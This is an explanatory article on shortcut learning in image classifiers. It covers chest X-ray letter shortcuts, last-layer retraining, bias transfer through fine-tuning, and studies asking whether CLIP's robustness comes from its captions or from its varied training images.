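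AUC depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so it can't show whether the shortcut weight shrank or the core weight grew. Converting Palepu and Beam's AUCs into standard deviations doesn't remove this ambiguity. The letter's effect on the image-text network fell from 1.8 to 0.6 standard deviations, which could mean that the network responded less to the letter or more to everything else. Anyone with their saved networks could find out which by just adding letters to test images and comparing the raw scores.

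*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of the argument about absent watermarks. Every update to a linear classifier is a multiple of some training input, so fine-tuning can change the weights only in directions spanned by the fine-tuning images. A linear classifier on the pixels of a 224-by-224 X-ray has 50,176 weights. The 2,235 images that Palepu and Beam used for fine-tuning could change those weights in at most 2,235 independent directions, and the effects of pretraining in the remaining directions would persist.

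Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including unused ones. This does very little over a short run. One of Salman and colleagues' fine-tuning runs lasted about 100 steps, and with their settings, weight decay would have reduced an unused weight by less than 0.1%.

The linear argument holds only approximately for deep networks. Filters that respond to the strokes of a letter may also respond to ribs and tubes, so fine-tuning on clean X-rays changes those filters and can accidentally weaken or strengthen the letter's effect.

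### The new head in the chest X-ray experiment

Palepu and Beam fine-tuned on images without letters, so nothing in the data directly corrected a network for relying on letters. But only the supervised network kept a head that had learned to use them, because the image-text encoder got a new head.

This difference alone can produce a gap between networks with the same encoder. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers. The first is the reading of the lungs from the example above, and the second is 0 on every clean X-ray. A letter adds 0.5 to the first number and 3.5 to the second. The old head has a weight of 1 on each, so a letter raises the score by 4, as before. Fine-tuning on clean images raises the first weight to 4 but leaves the second at 1. A letter now raises the score by 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 3.5 = 5.5, and the reversed AUC is Φ(2 − 5.5/4) = 0.73. A new head that starts with both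 weights at zero ends with weights of 4 and 0, so a letter raises the score by only 2 and the reversed AUC is 0.93.

The new head still responds to the letter because the encoder represents the letter partly as if it were disease. If the letter changed only the second number, a new head trained on clean images would not respond to it. This may be why Palepu and Beam's fine-tuned image-text network kept some of its reliance on the letter, since its encoder had learned during pretraining to place X-rays with a P near reports that mention fluid.

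Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference after fine-tuning came from the encoders rather than the heads. It also doesn't measure how fast the networks forgot the shortcut, because the published AUCs cover only the beginning and end of fine-tuning, which would have taken about 7,000 steps with batches of 32. The loss curves in the slides track performance on clean X-rays, which can improve without any change in how the network treats letters. A network trained with letters learns that an X-ray without a P rarely shows effusion, so it underestimates the risk on clean images. Raising the constant *b* corrects this and lowers the loss without changing any AUC.

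A better experiment would give both encoders new heads with the same starting weights and fine-tune them on the same clean images. Every hundred steps or so, it would record the AUC on the original, aligned and reversed sets, along with the average change in score when a letter is added. If the supervised encoder with a new head also reached an AUC of about 0.65 on reversed images, the old head would explain most of the published gap. If its AUC stayed near zero, the encoders would differ as Palepu and Beam believe. The reverse comparison would train a head for the image-text encoder on X-rays with letters, then fine-tune both models on clean ones. Several runs of each would show whether any difference in speed exceeds the variation between runs.

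*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) uses swaps of this kind to find where in a network the damage is. Suppose a network trained on clean images misclassifies 10 percent of clean test images, and one trained on images with a shortcut misclassifies 40 percent. If a new head trained on clean images lowers the second network's error rate to 25 percent, the old head caused 15 of the 30 percentage points of damage. The other 15 come from the encoder failing to learn core features or losing them, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call core feature forgetting.

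They made such swaps at several depths in four kinds of network, using datasets such as CIFAR-10 with a handwritten digit in the corner that usually matched the class. No single group of layers caused all the damage. The early layers did harm mainly by encoding the shortcut, and the later ones mainly by losing core features. A new head can't undo either change, but it can work around the encoded shortcut if enough of the core feature is left.

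### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut has often still learned enough of the core feature for a new last layer to use. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) take a normally trained network, discard its last layer and train a new one on a small held-out set. Every combination of label and shortcut is equally common in this set, so the shortcut is present but doesn't help predict the label, as in the last row of the table above. The method depends on the encoder having already learned the core feature.

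Kirichenko and colleagues tested the assumption on Waterbirds by training a network on images in which bird and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images, but 94 percent when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted. However, it had started from ImageNet weights and may have learned about birds in that pretraining.

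They also repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment with a digit stacked on a second picture, this time without pretraining. When the digit always matched the label, the network misclassified every image in the worst group. A new head could still classify the second picture with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did less well with photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, the new head did almost as well on all three kinds of picture as a network trained without the shortcut. So gradient starvation seems to prevent a network from learning the core feature only in extreme cases, where the shortcut never fails and the core feature is much harder to learn.

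*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied last-layer retraining to CLIP. The table lists its results under those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. ViT stands for vision transformer, a newer type of image network than ResNet.

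| Encoder | Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last layer retrained | Average, ordinary training | Average, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 45.6% | 73.2% | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CelebA | 52.8% | 82.2% | 93.9% | 91.6% |
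| CLIP ResNet-50 | CheXpert | 18.5% | 60.6% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT | Waterbirds | 57.9% | 89.7% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| CLIP ViT | CelebA | 23.3% | 85.6% | 94.3% | 90.8% |
| CLIP ViT | CheXpert | 14.1% | 68.1% | 90.5% | 76.6% |

Pretraining on images and text did not stop classifiers built on CLIP from relying on shortcuts, as Xue and colleagues had warned. Training a new last layer on balanced data corrected much of this without changing the layers below. Worst-group accuracy on the chest X-rays also improved greatly, but it stayed at or below 68 percent, and average accuracy fell by about 14 points. CLIP learned from web images, so its encoder may not represent the signs of lung disease well enough for any last layer to use. The ImageNet and CLIP rows are not a fair comparison of the two kinds of pretraining, because Kirichenko and colleagues had also trained their whole network on the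 birds and portraits.

The head has stopped using the shortcut, but the encoder still encodes it. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, measured how strongly CLIP encodes shortcuts in UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. Two pictures of the same type of car on the same kind of background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630 in the frozen encoder. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, almost as much as changing only the type of car, which lowered it to 0.584.

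An ordinary linear head on these vectors had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7 percent. Mertia and colleagues then trained a linear map that moves pictures of different cars apart when the encoder has placed them too close together. With this map in front of the head, worst-group accuracy rose to 81.2 percent. A linear map followed by a linear head is itself a linear head, apart from any rescaling of the vectors. So the frozen vectors already contained enough information about the cars, but ordinary training had failed to find the right weights.

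Removing a shortcut from the vectors can do more harm than leaving it in. Mertia and colleagues tried PRISM, an earlier method that finds the directions to remove from text descriptions of the shortcuts. The worst-group accuracy of a linear head fell to 3.2 percent when a language model guessed the shortcuts, and was only 17.7 percent when PRISM was given their true names. The text directions for background and object overlapped (cosine similarity 0.58). Mertia and colleagues suggest that removing one left part of the other behind, and that removing several directions can also remove information about the car.

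Retraining a single layer works poorly if the encoder mixes core features with shortcuts. *SWiFT* (2025), a paper on another fine-tuning method, reports that last-layer fine-tuning sometimes gave poor AUCs for this reason. Fine-tuning the whole network on rebalanced data didn't always make it unlearn a strong shortcut either.

### Shortcuts that survive a change of task

People rarely have balanced data that contains the shortcut. More often, they fine-tune a pretrained network on a new task without knowing which shortcuts it has learned. Salman and colleagues tested this case by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and training networks on the result. They then adapted these networks to new tasks whose training images had no yellow squares, and measured the share of correctly classified test images that a network got wrong once the square was added.

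When the encoder was frozen and a new head trained, networks that had learned about the square were consistently more sensitive to it, across a range of tasks, than networks pretrained on clean images. Putting the square on more of the dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted ones. Fine-tuning all the layers reduced the square's effect but didn't eliminate it. Most of these experiments used ResNet-18, and in a test on CIFAR-10 the other architectures seemed to resist the square better after full fine-tuning.

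The team then added the square at random to images from all classes of the new task. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the network's sensitivity to the square, but training only a new head did not remove it completely. In the linear example, both methods would remove it completely, but that example assumes that the shortcut shifts every representation by the same amount. A yellow square may instead hide or suppress different features in different images, and a linear head can't restore them.

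The result with a frozen encoder matters for the chest X-ray experiment because it shows that a network can still rely on a shortcut from pretraining after it gets a new head trained on clean images. The new head gave Palepu and Beam's image-text network an advantage, but it may not explain all of the network's improvement.

Ordinary features can persist in the same way. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats on pictures where people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 970 new pictures without people. Adding people to the test pictures still strongly affected its predictions, even when they had fine-tuned every layer. They also found that standard ImageNet networks associate yellow circles with tennis balls, a shortcut nobody had planted. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, these networks' predictions still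 shifted when the team pasted yellow circles onto the pictures. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were unaffected.

### How much data it takes to overwrite a shortcut

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They pretrained one network to recognise gender in CelebA portraits and three others to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured reliance on gender by comparing how often the network wrongly reported the attribute in women and in men.

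The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the others for 4 of the 11 attributes. The bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to see than gender. Pretraining on gender stopped making a difference at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

These figures measure how much data the networks needed, not how many training steps they needed on a fixed set of images. They are still some of the clearest evidence on what makes forgetting easy or hard. A pretrained shortcut lasts longer when it still helps predict the labels in the new data and when the core feature is hard to learn, the same conditions under which networks learn shortcuts in the first place.

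Small changes to the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the difference in error rates between men and women. Wang and Russakovsky trained a network to detect bags under the eyes, after pretraining it with MoCo, a method that needs no labels. When women made up 20 percent of the people with bags under their eyes, the network's false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share in the fine-tuning data to 30 percent reduced the gap to 27 points without lowering the AUC of 0.88. Raising it to 40 percent reduced the gap to 5 points and the AUC to 0.85.

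Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. That can only be part of the explanation, since some of the bias persisted even when Salman's team trained every layer. The linear example suggests another reason. Almost every portrait contains clues to gender, so each fine-tuning image can correct how the network uses them. The yellow square appeared in the fine-tuning images only when the team put it there to remove the bias. If this explanation is right, Palepu and Beam's clean X-rays were a slow way to make a network forget letters, and X-rays with randomly placed letters would have been faster.

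People can also make a network forget a shortcut on purpose. In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) put a red patch on half the bird pictures in CIFAR-10 and tried several ways to remove the patch's influence from a trained network. One method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the patched birds while keeping it low on all the other pictures. Unlike fine-tuning on clean images, this acts on the patch directly. But the patched pictures also show birds, so increasing the loss on them weakens the network's response to the birds as well as the patch, unless keeping the loss low on unpatched birds offsets this.

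### Learning a shortcut after the core feature

A network can lose good features much faster than it loses a shortcut. In *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features*, Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 until they classified every training image correctly. They then added a small square to each training image, whose colour indicated the class, and continued training. Although the networks had little left to gain, their accuracy on ordinary test images dropped abruptly to chance. Networks pretrained on ImageNet also lost accuracy when fine-tuned on ten classes with coloured squares.

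The damage extended beyond the head. In a network called VGG-19, the representations in almost every layer no longer resembled the earlier ones and varied in far fewer directions. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed the squares and trained on the original images again, the network learned more slowly than one starting from random weights and was still behind after the same amount of training.

Learning the letters might also have damaged the encoder of Palepu and Beam's supervised network, which would be another reason it recovered so slowly. If so, a new head would not have helped much, and the advantage of the image-text network would be real. But the supervised network was in much better condition when fine-tuning began, with an AUC of 0.872 on clean X-rays. One in ten of its training images had carried no letters, so using features of the lungs probably still reduced its training error.

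## Whether the robustness of CLIP comes from language or from data

A year before Palepu and Beam's experiment, OpenAI reported that CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier image classifiers when the test images changed. The result suggested that learning from text makes vision models robust. But CLIP also differed from those classifiers in its loss, the number and variety of its training images, and how it assigned images to classes, and any of these differences could have made it more robust.

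### What OpenAI reported in 2021

ImageNet classifiers sort photographs into 1,000 classes. To find out how well they cope with other images, researchers have built test sets that use some or all of the same classes but differ from ImageNet in style, setting or difficulty. The accuracies in the table are for one of OpenAI's CLIP models and come from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

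| Test set | Images | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The standard test photographs | 63.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 56.0% |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 69.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 42.3% |
| ObjectNet | Objects on varied backgrounds, seen from varied angles | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 31.4% |

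The figures for ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A aren't directly comparable with the 63.4 percent, because each dataset covers at most 200 of the classes and is easier in that respect.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues tested models on these five shifted test sets and two more made from videos. An ordinary ImageNet classifier, ResNet-101, made five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images by up to 75 percent.

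CLIP may be more robust partly because it was not trained on ImageNet, so it could not learn correlations that hold only there. Radford and colleagues warn in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations that its pretraining data share with the test images. They also say that the size and variety of CLIP's training data, or its use of text, could explain the robustness. When they trained a new classifier on CLIP's image vectors with ImageNet labels, most of the extra robustness disappeared. Later work on fine-tuning has examined this effect.

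### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on other test sets too, so a high score on sketches may only reflect a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that accounts for this. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80 percent on the standard test to 75 percent on the shifted one, while another's falls from 90 to 76 percent. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points rather than 5.

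The team took 78 standard ImageNet models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on ImageNet. On most of the shifts, the points lie close to a straight line after each accuracy *p* is replaced by its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The line gives an expected accuracy β(*x*) on the shifted images for a model with accuracy *x* on ImageNet:

logit β(*x*) = *w* · logit(*x*) + *b*,

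where *w* is the slope and *b* the intercept. If the slope is 1, doubling the odds of a correct answer on ImageNet also doubles the odds on the shifted images. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

its actual accuracy on the shifted images minus the expected accuracy. For example, one of the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained scored 68.3 percent on ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers with that accuracy get about 14 percent of ImageNet-Sketch right. The CLIP model got 44.8 percent right, so its effective robustness was about 31 points.

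A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Suppose the slope is 1 and a model on the line scores 60 percent on ImageNet and 40 percent on the shifted images. If it guessed at random on half the images in each set, it would score about 30 and 20 percent, since a random guess among 1,000 classes is almost never right. The line predicts 16 percent on the shifted images for a model that scores 30 percent on ImageNet, so effective robustness has risen from 0 to 4 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether accuracy on the shifted images went up. In Xue and colleagues' tests on real photographs, it hardly did.

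Taori's team evaluated 204 models before CLIP existed. Training on more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the best models gained only about 1 to 2 points on test sets such as ImageNet-V2. More data did not always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

### Training on the same images with and without captions

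Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to test each possible cause of CLIP's robustness separately. They ruled out the number of training images based on earlier work, which had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line relating standard test accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift.

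To test the effect of text, they found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one group of networks on these captions with CLIP's contrastive loss and another on the ImageNet labels. Both groups used the same version of ResNet-50 as the image encoder. The first two rows of the table compare networks with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. In the last row, the caption is just a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

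| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 20% of the images | 22.8% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Captions, 60% of the images | 23.0% | 17.6% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| Class name as caption, all images | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |

The captions gave no general advantage. The network trained on them did slightly worse than the one trained on labels on three of the four shifted test sets and better on the fourth, ObjectNet. The last row tests the contrastive loss separately from the text, using captions that contain only the class name and so carry no more information than a label. That network was a little more accurate on ImageNet than the one trained on labels but less accurate on all four shifted sets, so the loss didn't help either. The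 comparison isn't perfect, because Fang and colleagues used a different optimiser and a different number of passes through the data for each kind of training.

The captions were also poor descriptions. The class name appears in 94 percent of them, but the rest of the text often has little to do with how the object looks. One photograph of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". Networks trained on all the images with their full captions reached only 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet. In Xue and colleagues' theory, the advantage of contrastive training depends on captions that describe how the core feature varies, and these captions mostly don't.

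A text encoder trained on half a million captions might also represent them poorly. To check this, Fang's team repeated the training with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. In one version they froze it. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5 to 38.3 percent, but effective robustness did not improve.

None of these networks came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models, so the team turned to YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They started with an encoder trained on the images alone by SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two randomly altered copies of the same picture. They fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet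 and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million pairs scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two had similar effective robustness, although the classifier used the captions only for labels and had no language model.

SimCLR and similar methods gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet, so contrastive learning from images isn't enough by itself to produce it. The wording of the class descriptions at test time didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred trials with different templates, class names and random extra words, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does.

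Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images. They think text helps indirectly, because web captions let developers train on a wider range of images without labeling them. The experiments strongly support the claim that the choice of images matters more than the captions, but they don't establish which property of the images matters, since YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways besides variety.

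A difference in training images can't explain Palepu and Beam's result, because their supervised and image-text networks trained on the same X-rays. CLIP's scores on sketches and unusual photographs are also not evidence that training on radiology reports keeps a network from using printed letters as a shortcut.

### When captions lead to better features

Captions can improve an encoder without improving its effective robustness. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR, matching the two as closely as they could by using the same images, the same random alterations to those images and the same type of image encoder. They froze each encoder, trained a linear head for each of 12 other classification tasks, and averaged the accuracies.

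They used three datasets of captioned images. Paid annotators described the important parts of each picture in MS-COCO. Conceptual Captions uses filtered text from web pages, and YFCC uses whatever people wrote when they posted a photograph on Flickr. They also used BLIP, a captioning model, to write new captions for the Conceptual Captions and YFCC images. In the last column, each image has five captions, and training picks one at random each time it uses the image. Human annotators wrote the five for MS-COCO, and BLIP wrote those for the other two datasets.

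| Training images | SimCLR | CLIP, original caption | CLIP, one BLIP caption | CLIP, five captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, about 120,000 | 56.0% | 57.5% | – | 61.3% |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9% | 53.1% | 53.7% | 57.8% |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5% | 34.7% | 54.8% | 58.8% |

SimCLR did about equally well on all three sets of images, while CLIP's results depended heavily on the captions. On YFCC, training with the original captions produced a much worse encoder than training without text, and replacing them with BLIP's descriptions closed nearly all of the gap. More data also made up for poor captions. With 500,000 YFCC images, CLIP scored 58.8 percent using the original captions, compared with 55.4 percent for SimCLR. SimCLR gained little from additional images beyond a certain point, so it did not catch up.

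CLIP's performance depended on how consistent and complete the captions were, as well as how detailed. On MS-COCO, Santurkar and colleagues wrote artificial captions that listed every labelled object and always used the same word for the same object. CLIP scored 59.2 percent with these and 57.5 percent with single captions by human annotators. When the artificial captions left out some objects and varied the words, it scored 56.6 percent. Radiology reports resemble the MS-COCO captions in describing what is visible, but radiologists differ in their wording and don't mention every finding.

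An encoder trained on MS-COCO's labels did better on MS-COCO than the one trained on captions (90.6 against 88.4 percent) but averaged only 47.2 percent on the other tasks. So captions can teach an encoder features that labels don't. These experiments didn't test whether a classifier built on the caption-trained encoder would use those features when a shortcut is available.

Small differences in how a model processes images can easily be mistaken for effects of text. When the team switched to CLIP's usual alterations, which only resize and crop the image, CLIP's average accuracy fell by 10 percent and SimCLR's by 50 percent. A comparison that used only these alterations would have made the captions seem far more valuable than they were. Such differences can also make CLIP look worse than it should. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP's vision transformers ranked below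 supervised ones on images with added noise, mainly because of the constants that the models use to rescale pixel values before processing an image. Changing those constants made the CLIP models more robust.

### Test images that resemble the training images

Hundreds of millions of web images probably include sketches, paintings and cartoons, so ImageNet-Sketch may not differ much from CLIP's training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 3.1 percent of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions that developers use to train open versions of CLIP. ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04 percent. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69 percent of the sketches with near-copies, but 35 percent of the sketches least similar to its training images.

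To find out how much this mattered, the team removed duplicates from LAION and added the ImageNet training images. Then, for each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.8 percent on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2 percent without the deletions. Its effective robustness was still about 31 points, so near-copies explain only a small part of the advantage.

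The deletions left many sketches in the training data. If a test image showed a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole styles of image instead in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions such as drawings and paintings, or ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort other images. At least 6.4 percent of the images in the most heavily pruned dataset from the earlier study were renditions.

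They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images with different mixtures of styles. The table gives average accuracies on test sets from which they had removed images in the wrong style.

| Training images (57 million) | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
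| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, the model lost more than half its accuracy on renditions, even though every training image still had a caption. The filter had also removed ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures mostly of text, but adding renditions alone restored the accuracy. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. This makes it less likely that more photographs would solve the problem, though OpenAI's dataset was seven times as large as the larger of these sets.

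On three test sets of photographs, ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION's styles. So CLIP's robustness on sketches depends mainly on having drawings in its training data, while its robustness on unusual photographs comes from something else, perhaps the greater variety of photographs on the web.

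These results fit the view that networks keep relying on a shortcut when their training data contain too few counterexamples. Networks trained on photographs tend to rely on texture, such as fur or feathers, which drawings usually simplify or leave out. A captioned drawing of a dog is a counterexample, because the caption still contains "dog" but the fur is missing. Mayilvahanan's team didn't test whether the drawings made the models rely less on texture, so this is only one possible reason the drawings helped.

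A more recent comparison suggests that text may have a small effect. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares CLIP models with supervised classifiers trained on the same mixtures of photographs and other styles. The CLIP models were consistently slightly more robust. Their advantage was clearest when the training data included the test style for some classes but not for the ones being tested. When the training data didn't include the test style at all, supervised classifiers sometimes matched them. The paper suggests that richer captions may explain the difference, as Xue and colleagues' theory would predict. But the difference was much smaller than the 31-point gap between a CLIP model and ImageNet classifiers on sketches.

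### The choice of reference test

Part of CLIP's effective robustness may come from using ImageNet as the reference test for every model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC. When accuracy on ImageNet was used to predict accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the YFCC models mostly did better than predicted. When the prediction was based on a test set built from YFCC images, the ImageNet models did better than predicted instead.

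This happens because a model tends to do poorly on a reference test that doesn't match its training data. Suppose an ImageNet model and a YFCC model have the same accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC model probably scores lower on ImageNet, so the line gives it a lower expected accuracy on ImageNet-V2, and it looks more robust. With the YFCC test as the reference, the ImageNet model looks more robust for the same reason.

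Shi and colleagues therefore use both reference tests at once. If *x* is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and *y* its accuracy on the YFCC test, the expected accuracy is given by

logit β(*x*, *y*) = *w*ₓ · logit(*x*) + *w*ᵧ · logit(*y*) + *b*.

The models lie close to the plane that this equation describes, and CLIP's apparent advantage shrinks considerably. A parallel test with small photographs shows roughly how large the correction is. Models trained on ImageNet had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test, when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, and 0.6 points when ImageNet was added as a second reference.

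The new measure has weaknesses. Adding a second reference can't worsen the fit to the models used to draw the plane, even if it corrects no real bias. The team also included the CLIP models when fitting the plane, so the fit could partly hide any advantage they all shared. The labels for the YFCC test came from automatically matching captions to class names. Still, the reversal doesn't depend on the plane. It means that effective robustness measured against ImageNet alone can't establish that one training method is more robust than another when the training images differ.

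### Robust models that rely on shortcuts

Even a correct measurement of effective robustness would not show how much a model relies on shortcuts, because a distribution shift can leave the link between a shortcut and the label intact. ImageNet-V2 follows nearly the same collection procedure as ImageNet, so its photographs of cows probably show about as much grass. A model that recognises cows by the grass would do well on both datasets.

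Shortcuts are especially hard to detect from average accuracy when there are many classes. Suppose 5 percent of the cows in a test set are not on grass, and a model misclassifies all of them. If cows are one of 1,000 equally common classes, these errors lower the model's accuracy by 0.005 percentage points. Shortcuts that affect many classes have a larger effect, but if the standard ImageNet models rely on them too, the line fitted to those models already reflects the lost accuracy. A CLIP model that relied on these shortcuts equally would then have an effective robustness of about zero.

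Low accuracy on shifted images also does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut. The CLIP model trained only on photographs may have done badly on drawings because it relied on texture, or because it had never learned what an ear or a wheel looks like when drawn in a few lines.

ObjectNet comes closer to a test of shortcuts, because its creators deliberately varied the backgrounds. It is also the test on which Fang's caption-trained networks did better than label-trained networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. But ObjectNet also varies the angle of the object, so the gain may not be related to backgrounds. Networks trained with only the class name as a caption did not show this gain.

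In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) looked at such factors one at a time using ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's test photographs for features such as an unusual pose, colour or background. They tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 models without image-text pretraining, and compared each model's accuracy on images with a given feature to its overall accuracy. The CLIP models did better than expected from their overall accuracy on six of ten features, including texture, shape and colour, and worse on pose and on objects only partly in view.

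On unusual backgrounds, the factor closest to the example of cows and grass, the CLIP models followed the same trend as the other models. The source of the training data also mattered here, as models trained on OpenAI's data coped better than models trained on LAION. However, these results compare different photographs, and a picture with an unusual background may be hard for other reasons.

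## Shortcuts that image-text models learn from web data

A network can learn only the shortcuts that its training data contain, so a model trained on web images and captions may learn different shortcuts than an ImageNet classifier does. Most of the tests on which CLIP did well were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues instead built a test, CounterAnimal, around the weaknesses of CLIP. They also proved that contrastive training can fail when a shortcut is strong.

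### Animals on common and unusual backgrounds

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They took animal names from ImageNet's classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal. They removed unsuitable photographs by hand, such as those that showed the wrong animal or hid most of it. They then labelled the background of each remaining photograph as one of 14 kinds, including snow, grass, water and sky. After running a CLIP model on the photographs, they kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group.

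The finished test has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model in the last step was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. (The "B" stands for "base", the size of the vision transformer, and 32 is the width in pixels of the patches into which it divides an image.) This model recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 percent of those on grass. It recognised 87.8 percent of vultures against the sky but 41.8 percent of those in trees.

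Wang and colleagues then tested other CLIP models without fine-tuning, along with supervised ImageNet classifiers. Every model chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table's last column gives the factor by which the odds of a correct answer fall from the easy photographs to the hard ones, calculated from the two accuracies.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Odds divided by |
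|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B, captions | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's data, captions | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B, captions | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, captions | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 2.4 |
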